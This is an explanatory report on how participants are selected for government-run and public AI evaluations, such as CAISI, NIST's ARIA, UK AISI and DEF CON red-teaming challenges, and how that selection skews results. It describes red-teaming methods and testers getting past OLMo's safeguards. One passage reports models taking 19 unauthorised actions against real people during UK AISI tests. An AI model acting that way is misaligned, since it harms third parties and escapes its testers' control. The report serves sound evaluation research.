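# Who takes part in government-run and public evaluations of AI models, and how that choice affects the results

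## What these evaluations are and where selection enters

Government-run evaluations of AI are tests of an AI model or application that a public body carries out, commissions or organises. Public evaluations are tests that outsiders can join or that run on a public platform, with or without government involvement. An exercise can be both, as when a national standards institute invites any adult in the country to try to mislead a chatbot. The organiser sets the rules and decides who may enter, and testers probe the system or just use it. Most of these exercises cover only the organisations that volunteered or accepted an invitation, and only the testers who took part, so how far a result holds for anyone else depends on who those participants were.

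### Models, applications and kinds of test

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. People seldom use a model by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, an application that people can interact with, which combines one or more models with components such as a user interface or content filters. An application can fail even if its model is sound, for instance because someone loaded it with out-of-date documents. A filter can also make an application safe by blocking unsafe outputs from its model.

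Tenbury is an invented company with fourteen employees and one product, a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs and notice periods. It rents a model from a large AI firm, adds instructions, a store of housing law and a filter, and sells the result to housing associations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "developer" for any organisation that designs, builds, integrates, adapts or combines AI models or systems, so Tenbury and the firm it rents from are both developers. Tenbury is a smaller developer, outside the handful of firms with the most capable models, and has no testing team of its own. A housing association that puts the chatbot on its website is a deployer, because it uses an AI system in its own services. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that companies in Tenbury's position may be unable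 or unwilling to run serious tests, and may trust instead that the underlying model is safe enough.

Evaluations also use different kinds of test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, runs the ARIA programme to study what happens when people use AI applications. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out three kinds of test for the programme. Model testing runs automated scripts to confirm that an application does what its maker claims. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In field testing, people use the system for an ordinary task in the ordinary way. For example, a red teamer might give Tenbury's chatbot a false identity and ask for another tenant's address, while a field tester with a broken boiler might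 ask who must pay for the repair.

ARIA counts both releasing content that a scenario's rules prohibit and withholding content that they permit as failures. Ordinary users seem more likely than attackers to encounter over-cautious refusals, since they need the answers. Schwartz and colleagues hold that because red teaming is adversarial, it cannot on its own give a complete picture of a system's risks, let alone its benefits.

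### Four arrangements, by who decides on entry

Testing under an agreement requires the consent of both a government and a developer. Pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer makes it available, usually depends on such an agreement because nobody else has the model yet. The main American body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since been renamed again, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding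 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In an open call, the organiser publishes conditions and any organisation or person who meets them may enter. NIST describes its long-running technology evaluations as "open to all who have interest", and ARIA accepts applications from around the world. Some open calls are more selective than others. Kennedy and colleagues report that model owners had to apply to join a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in 2024, and that the organisers judged each application against set criteria. Four owners' products went forward.

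A public contest invites testers, who compete for points, prizes or standing. Developers may volunteer their systems, or the organiser may choose which to test. An evaluation can easily combine a contest with an invitation to developers. ARIA's pilot tested applications that developers had submitted, and ran its red teaming as a contest open to any US resident aged eighteen or over. Kennedy and colleagues count 457 people who enrolled.

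In the fourth arrangement, the organiser tests a model that is already available, and can decide to do so alone. Testing an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, requires no permission from its developer. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It later evaluated another, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and tested its cyber capabilities, on which Z.ai had published no results. Testers have less freedom with a model that runs only on its developer's or a host's servers. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, before the planned release of its weights, and ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way it was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

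### Five stages of selection

Selection happens in five stages, which determine who is eligible or invited; who accepts; which version they submit and on what terms; who tests it and where they direct their effort; and what the organiser or developer publishes. Tenbury's chatbot can go through all five. Both the company and the figures in its story are invented.

A government centre that examines the most capable models for national-security risks would have no reason to contact Tenbury, but a housing ministry might. Suppose the ministry issues an open call for chatbots that advise tenants, and asks for an English-language product that testers can reach online. Sixty such chatbots are on sale, and forty qualify. The other twenty include the ones that serve tenants mainly in other languages, so the eligible chatbots are already unrepresentative of the market before any developer decides whether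 to join.

Nine of the forty companies accept. Tenbury is one of them, because it has an engineer free for a month and a mention on the ministry's website would help sales. A competitor whose chatbot made up a court ruling last spring declines. The nine are probably a little better on average than the forty, even though nobody has cheated. The ministry can't check this because it has no test results from the other thirty-one.

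Tenbury now has to choose between entering the version tenants are using today and next month's, which has a tighter filter. It enters next month's. The terms of access also leave room for selection. In ARIA, the application stays online under the participating team's control, because Schwartz and colleagues judged it untenable to import whole systems and freeze their state for testing. An organiser in that position relies on the developer to keep the version unchanged. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards (the training, filters and other measures that should stop harmful output) because the centre wants to know what a model is capable of. In the comparison for Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed American models, whose parameters are not public, with system-level safeguards off. The public versions have these safeguards on, so the scores are for a configuration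 that customers cannot buy. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sensibly begin their list of questions for planning red teaming by asking which version is under evaluation and what guardrails it already has.

Eighty volunteers sign up to test the nine chatbots over a weekend. Most are computer security students, and nearly all write in English. Within ten minutes someone discovers that Tenbury's chatbot will write insulting limericks about landlords, and the testers spend much of the weekend on these. No one asks it in Bengali what to do about an eviction letter. Feffer and colleagues found much the same pattern in real exercises. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some testers under time pressure kept returning to one area of risk because it easily produced harmful output, which can leave harder areas untested. ARIA's interface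 hides which application testers are facing, which should stop them from targeting a famous name but doesn't change who enrolled.

The ministry then publishes the average score for the nine entrants without naming them. Tenbury, which scored well, prints its own score in a brochure, while the two weakest entrants don't publish theirs. Current practice gives readers little protection against such selective reporting. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found that specific examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found were shared in only three. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test their systems.

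How testers get access to a model affects which stages of selection matter most. A developer can't keep a downloadable model out of an evaluation by refusing to take part, because testers can use the same weights as everyone else. The organiser still decides which models are worth testing, and the same questions about effort and publication remain.

### Finding flaws, estimating rates, ranking products

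Selection bias is the difference between the result for those who took part and the result for the whole group someone wants to draw a conclusion about. It can arise without bad faith, and a larger exercise does not remove it. Another thousand volunteers of the same kind would make the ministry's figure more precise, but the figure would still describe people like those volunteers rather than the whole group.

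*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to explain the step from sample to population. In the example, 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 per cent on standard care. These figures are beyond dispute as a description of the people in the trial, but "the new treatment is better" is a claim about patients who were never in it, and it needs further support. The same step occurs in AI testing, often without comment. How much damage it does depends on how the organiser wants to use the result.

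How testers are selected matters very little when the aim is to find a flaw. If one volunteer gets Tenbury's chatbot to disclose another tenant's address, and an engineer can reproduce it, the flaw is real, however unusual the volunteer. Unusual testers are arguably an advantage, since they try what the developer did not think of. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that for rare failures, a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model can produce it, whereas a test that finds nothing is very weak evidence that it cannot.

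Estimating how common a flaw is asks much more of the sample. A clean result can certainly carry weight. If a system gives harmful answers one time in a hundred, a run of 299 independent prompts has less than a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. And if 520 such prompts produce no harmful answer, Kaur calculates, one can put the failure rate below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174, with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound applies to prompts like those in the test. Without some reason to think that real use resembles them it places no limit on failures in real use, because the failures may all sit in a region that testers seldom enter and customers enter daily. Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with 9,089 queries from a log of real chatbot conversations, and found the test prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. (The log records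 ordinary use, so the comparison leaves open how closely the test prompts resemble the requests of real attackers.)

Contests usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed. But Kaur counts a hundred messages from one person, each adapted to the last reply, as a single trial. The ministry's eighty volunteers may therefore log thousands of attempts but supply far fewer independent observations.

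Ranking products is harder still, because it requires two comparable estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another, which no doctor would accept. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same defect, because rates with the same name use different rules for what counts as an attempt or a success. Ranking also requires larger samples. Kaur calculates that an organiser needs about 3,679 prompts per product to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one product fails half as often as another, at failure rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent.

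If every product faces the same unrepresentative testers, the ranking still holds when the skew affects all the products alike, but it can be wrong when the skew favours one of them. Suppose Tenbury's chatbot answers 2 per cent of English questions and 20 per cent of Bengali questions wrongly, while a rival is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both languages. The ministry's volunteers write in English, so they rank Tenbury first. If three in ten of the tenants' questions are in Bengali, Tenbury's chatbot will be wrong 7.4 per cent of the time when tenants use it, and the rival is the better buy.

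## Which developers governments test before release

Tenbury could enter the housing ministry's trial by filling in a form, but governments choose developers more narrowly when they test models before release. In the United States and Britain, these tests normally require the developer's agreement, and the testing bodies have sought it from the firms with the most capable models. The European Union has binding rules, but these mainly require developers to test their own models. A company like Tenbury falls outside nearly all of these arrangements, although several may well cover the firm it rents its model from.

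### CAISI's agreements

The American agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each promised the centre access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the centre and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, their agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's announcement did not name the earlier partners, but they were probably OpenAI and Anthropic. The commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

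The agreements cover assessments before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The main benefit of developers' consent is probably that they often supply models with reduced safeguards. An outsider who tests a closed model through its public service can't switch the safeguards off, so if the model refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with an attack, the outsider learns how capable it is on only the other five.

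CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 counts tests, so readers can't tell from it how many developers have taken part or what share of eligible developers that is. One company could account for a dozen of the tests by submitting several models, or the same model several times. The total may also include some of CAISI's tests of Chinese models, which needed no agreement.

A company can partner with the centre without having its own models tested. Scale AI, for example, contributed DualChem, a set of test questions that should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

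The extra S in "CAISSI" probably comes from President Trump's executive order of September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre used the new name again in November, when it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to evaluating uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. Anyone, including Tenbury, may comment until 22 February 2027, so the centre consults a far wider group about its methods than the developers whose models it chooses to test.

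### Executive Order 14409

A second American route to pre-release testing, based on a model's capabilities, opened in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the process. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

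The agencies first build a classified benchmark to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They use it to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cyber-defence agency. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

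The order then calls for the agencies and developers to design a voluntary framework together. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might get covered models. They would use the models to defend their own systems, and the order gives them no part in the testing.

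The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. A developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 October and the public on 1 November could give the government access from 1 September. Section 3 of the order ends by ruling out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

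This rule selects models only by their hacking ability. At least as the order is worded, a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold, as would a medical chatbot that regularly got doses wrong. The narrow scope fits the rule's purpose, since a government worried about attacks on power stations gains little by examining software for housing associations. But most developers will never have a covered model, and the results will describe only the few systems that are best at hacking.

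Testing before release also depends on whether developers are willing, because the framework leaves it to them to come forward. A firm with a very capable model could choose not to, and release the model without any designation. Officials could then test it only after release, through the public service if nothing else.

The agencies met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who confirmed on or before 4 August that the framework was complete and that talks on next steps had begun. The White House presented it to companies the same week. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and a headline in the same newsletter adds Microsoft. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but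 that does not mean they have submitted models for testing.

The administration did not publish the framework, so its contents are known only through people who were briefed on it. Nolan reports that it covers models that are closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If the reports are right, the framework is narrower than the order, which does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

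Leaving out open-weight models spares their developers a review that might delay a launch, which helps a firm trying to catch up. But it also denies them whatever credit the review brings, and Nolan found smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would move to closed models that seemed to have government approval. How serious this is depends on whether buyers mistake a hacking test for a general mark of quality, as a hospital's purchasing department might if it doesn't know what the test covered. The exclusion also covers the open-weight releases that worry US officials most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

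The framework also affects which version of a model is tested. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of them. A company that relies on its unreleased model for its own research would therefore get less of that research done during the review.

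### The White House accord

Six companies made further promises at the end of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI instead of SpaceX, but SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in the year.

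Under the accord, companies hire outside auditors; they do not agree to government testing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline, with dates in January for standards on controls and for reviews by boards. An auditor that the company chooses and pays is in a different position from an official with a classified benchmark, even if both examine the same model. According to Open Magazine, the White House was also considering making the commitments legally binding.

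The six companies that signed the accord are not the same as those that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Nvidia signed the accord, but CAISI did not list it among the developers in its May announcement. The accord's signatories are also not a list of the companies the US government tests.

### Britain's access, and an American request

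UK AISI grew out of the first global AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models. The institute needs developers' consent for early access, and much of what it tests has come from American firms. Google gave it early access to Gemini 3 in 2025. In July 2026 the institute tested the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access on and key safety filters off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during those tests, and that the institute began building tighter network controls. Developers who provide a model in this state are trusting the tester to contain it, which is one reason such access is hard to extend to every organisation that wants it.

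The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed a US government request that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic not share models with UK AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relays the report but gives no date for the original request, so it is unclear how long the request lasted or how many models it affected. Reuters had no immediate reply from the president's representatives or from either company.

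The episode shows that a model can go untested because a third party objected, even when both the developer and UK AISI want the test. So if UK AISI has no pre-release results for an American model from 2026, that is only weak evidence that the developer refused.

### Who must take part under EU rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any organisation, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Such a model can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission powers to enforce them a year later. All providers must keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by adversarial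 testing. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can estimate this total without testing the model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

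Training compute is a crude proxy for capability, since a well-trained smaller model can outperform an inefficiently trained larger one. But unlike with the NSA's classified benchmark, a developer knows before training starts whether its model will cross a compute threshold, and doesn't need to volunteer for a test to find out. The European threshold also applies to open-weight models, because the exemptions for open-source releases don't cover models with systemic risk.

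These particular duties don't apply to Tenbury because it has not built a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification is substantial, and they suggest a threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original model. Tenbury added instructions and a store of housing law, which requires no training.

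The Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate those models themselves and answer to the regulator. Even these models face no routine government test before release. The Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation, and can require access to the model to do so, if a developer's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter are expected to bring in independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, except in some cases, such as when no qualified evaluator can be found. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a number of small European companies. xAI signed only the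 safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that refuses the code is still bound by the law. If Meta's models cross the threshold, it has the same duties as Google and must show by other means that it meets them. The European list is therefore a poor guide to which companies must test, though it does show which ones accepted the code's approach to testing.

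### Voluntary and compulsory entry

Critics of the American arrangements object mainly that they depend on companies' consent. In September 2026 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They wrote that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The same month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) welcomed proposals to put independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could require every company to have them.

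Senate negotiators were by then working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December there were three other proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None has become law.

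The bills differ over who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the bipartisan bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), about two weeks before Hashim and colleagues described the discussion draft. Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would both leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. If developers could pick their own verifier, they could still influence who examined them, even if the law required every developer to take part.

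A developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it at all, and a rule that applied only at release would miss this internal use. CAISI sees such a model only if the developer chooses to cooperate. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal deployment and remove that choice, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028.

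Making testing compulsory most clearly affects claims about the leading developers as a group. Suppose ten developers have models above a threshold. Seven volunteer, and their models fail a safety test 2 per cent of the time. The other three, whose models would fail 12 per cent of the time, do not take part. The voluntary programme reports an average failure rate of 2 per cent, while a compulsory one would report 5 per cent. A better test could not close this gap, because the three developers' models would still not be tested.

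Mandatory testing also has drawbacks. Developers who cooperate supply versions with reduced safeguards and can answer testers' questions, while a company under compulsion might give only what the law required. Enforcement is also harder against a foreign developer that posts its weights online. In Nolan's report, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes even the present framework as a "de facto licensing regime". Hashim and colleagues give a similar description, saying that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, participation in US testing is already less voluntary than the text of the executive order suggests, and developers face pressure without the published rules that a statute would bring.

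The three bills are aimed at advanced AI, so they would bring in reluctant firms at the top of the market but few of the other developers that current programmes miss. Tenbury, for example, would not be included. A government that wanted to know how often chatbots mislead tenants would still need a separate evaluation with different entry conditions.

### Developers and programmes

The table shows the main developers' involvement in each programme. "Not known" means that a developer may have taken part without a public announcement. The framework column records attendance at the August meeting, which does not prove that a company has submitted a model. The EU code column is based on the August 2025 list, and the UK AISI column includes tests after release.

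| Developer | CAISI agreement | Framework under Order 14409 | White House accord | EU code of practice | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, August 2024 | At the meeting | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, August 2024 | At the meeting | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google, with Google DeepMind | Yes, May 2026 | At the meeting | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, May 2026 | At the meeting | Absent | Signed | Not known |
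| xAI, part of SpaceX | Yes, May 2026 | Not known | Signed, as SpaceX | Safety chapter only | Not known |
| Meta | Not known | At the meeting | Signed | Refused | Not known |
| Nvidia | Not known | At the meeting | Signed | Absent | Not known |
| Amazon | Not known | Not known | Absent | Signed | Not known |
| Mistral AI | Not known | Not known | Absent | Signed | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Not known; tested after release | Open weights apparently excluded | Absent | Absent | Not known |
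| Moonshot AI | Not known; tested after launch | Open weights apparently excluded | Absent | Absent | Yes, after launch |
| Application makers such as Tenbury | Not known | Outside its scope | Absent | Outside its scope unless they also provide a model | Not known |

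## Which developers enter open calls and public exercises

Public exercises in the United States have let in a few developers that the pre-release programmes leave out. Four of these exercises, held between August 2023 and October 2024, tested systems from at most 17 developers in total. Two ran at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas. The others were the pilot of NIST's ARIA programme and a smaller event, at a security conference in Virginia, that recruited its testers through the pilot. Over that period, organisers went from working with well-known model makers to taking applications from companies with products to sell.

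### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON

In August 2023 the Generative Red Team Challenge let conference-goers attack language models, which are AI models that generate text. Eight developers supplied the models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part and Scale AI built the testing platform, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers were SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI; the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; and Humane Intelligence, which specialises in evaluating AI.

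The developers seem to have joined by invitation. Alan Mislove, then an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote afterwards that the administration had announced the plan in May, when the president and vice president met several leading AI companies at the White House. The office then gave the organisers technical help with the design. Neither Mislove nor the press release mentions an application process or any criteria for developers, so the eight were probably the companies that accepted an invitation from the White House and the organisers.

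The companies also helped design the test. Humane Intelligence led the work, and the White House and civil society groups were partners too. The 21 tasks followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of White House principles for protecting the public from harm by automated systems. Testers tried, for example, to make a model get a sum wrong, invent an ocean or misstate a citizen's rights. It is hard to tell whether the companies' involvement made the tasks easier. Eight competitors would have struggled to agree on tasks that favoured one of them, but they shared an interest in avoiding tasks that would embarrass them all.

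About 2,500 people lined up on the first morning. Each tester got 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, with the tasks in random order, and 2,244 people had a turn over two and a half days. To reach beyond the people who already go to hackers' conferences, SeedAI worked with a network of community colleges, led by Houston Community College, and with groups such as the Knight Foundation to find students from underserved backgrounds, and paid for them to attend. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides with the first results, reports 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of all testers. Another group, Black Tech Street, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the historic Greenwood district. The organisers describe no similar effort to bring in small developers.

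The testers held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them for grading as successes. The judges accepted 2,702, which is 15 per cent of all conversations and 42 per cent of submissions. The slides give the share of submissions as 45.39 per cent, which would fit if about 430 had not yet been graded. These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to make them fail and chose which tasks to work on. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and only 191 about whether a model treated minority and majority groups inconsistently.

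Humane Intelligence published the fuller findings in 2024, in a report whose authors included staff from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary. The most useful finding for ordinary users is that people can unintentionally cause a model to make errors. Someone who mentions a preference or speaks with authority may get an agreeable answer instead of an accurate one. Another finding was that models mostly matched the harmfulness of what a user wrote and did not push the user further.

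The paper presents these results as observations of language models "as a class of models". Eight systems whose makers agreed to take part are weak support for such a general claim, particularly as some companies submitted research models with little safety training and others submitted products with extra layers of protection. The data did not label conversations by company, so readers could not separate the results for these two kinds of system. The finding about agreeable answers is safer than the rest because it holds even if only some models behave this way.

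### One developer and its documentation

The following year's challenge had a single developer, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people at DEF CON tested the institute's language model, OLMo. Most of the co-authors worked for the institute or its partner in the exercise, the UL Research Institutes, so the paper is largely the organisers' and the developer's own account.

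OLMo is one of the most open language models, so anyone could have tested it without its developer's permission. But the event needed the developer to judge and act on what testers found. For two days, the developer's staff and partners were in the room, deciding which reports were good enough and changing the model's documentation when a tester proved it wrong.

That documentation, known as a model card, describes what a model is for and how well it should perform. The institute deliberately made the card too ambitious, claiming that OLMo supported all common uses, so that testers would have plenty to disprove. A report had to show that a flaw mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. Testers filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

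The reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because a tester had produced a single bad answer rather than a pattern. They then added $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. Testers found they could mass-produce small tricks for getting past the safeguards, and at the end of the first day the reviewers stopped paying $50 for those. The platform logged every prompt and answer, so testers could not show only the attempts that had worked.

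One of the more valuable results came from a tester with a background in policy research, who noticed that the card could be taken to cover legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong. The institute changed the card to rule out this use. Most other reports concerned the content filter, as one would expect from a group of hackers. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers probably managed to judge every report partly because the testers had such similar experience.

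Taking part in this way requires a lot of staff time and expertise from a developer. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 reports to a small scientific paper that needs peer review, and the panel could consult experts in law and security. A company of Tenbury's size could not have staffed such a panel. A research institute that already publishes its models and data also has less to hide than a company, so the institute's willingness to take part is weak evidence of how many commercial developers would accept the same terms.

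### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot had the most open entry rule of the four exercises. In its FAQ, NIST (2024) explained that it does not choose which systems to test and tests only those their owners submit. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules for entry.

Developers had to do a good deal to take part. Registration ran from 15 to 30 August 2024 and testing opened on 2 September, although NIST had published a first version of the plan in May. An application had to hold a text conversation, start each session from the same state and handle up to 2,000 exchanges for each scenario it entered. All testing was in English. Teams signed a data agreement. NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* shows that they also had to describe their system, their own testing methods and the computers the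 system ran on.

They also had to fit their application to one of three scenarios that NIST had invented:

- In TV Spoilers, the application discusses a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that suits a person's diet, allergies and budget, which tests whether it serves different groups equally well.
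- In Pathfinder, it gives travel advice, and the risk is that it states false information with confidence.

NIST used stand-ins so that it could study a type of failure without handling real personal data, and could reuse the test for other products. The applications in the pilot were therefore not necessarily ones that anybody was selling, which is a drawback for a small company. Tenbury would have had to turn its housing chatbot into a television guide, and a housing association would have learned little from a good score for keeping the end of a drama secret.

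*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations entered seven applications, so at least three of them entered only one each. The abstract does not give the organisations' names or countries.

Every application had to go through model testing, red teaming and field testing. For the red teaming, Humane Intelligence ran an online qualifying contest in which the 457 enrolled US residents competed to make the applications break the scenarios' rules. Kennedy and colleagues count only three language models in this contest, perhaps because some of the seven applications shared a model. Schwartz and colleagues planned to use volunteers from the federal government for field testing. NIST planned larger field tests for the full programme, with several thousand people (*AI Evaluations*, 2024).

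Far fewer people contributed to the published scores than enrolled in the contest. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three pairs of application and scenario, based on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and experts' judgements of 196 sessions. Some of the other 406 people who enrolled may have tested different applications, or never started. An enrolment figure can therefore overstate how many people contributed to a result.

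Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. An application's overall score is its highest score from the three kinds of test.

| Application | Model behind it | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Proprietary | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | Open-source | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
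| Meal planner | Open-source, with further training | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

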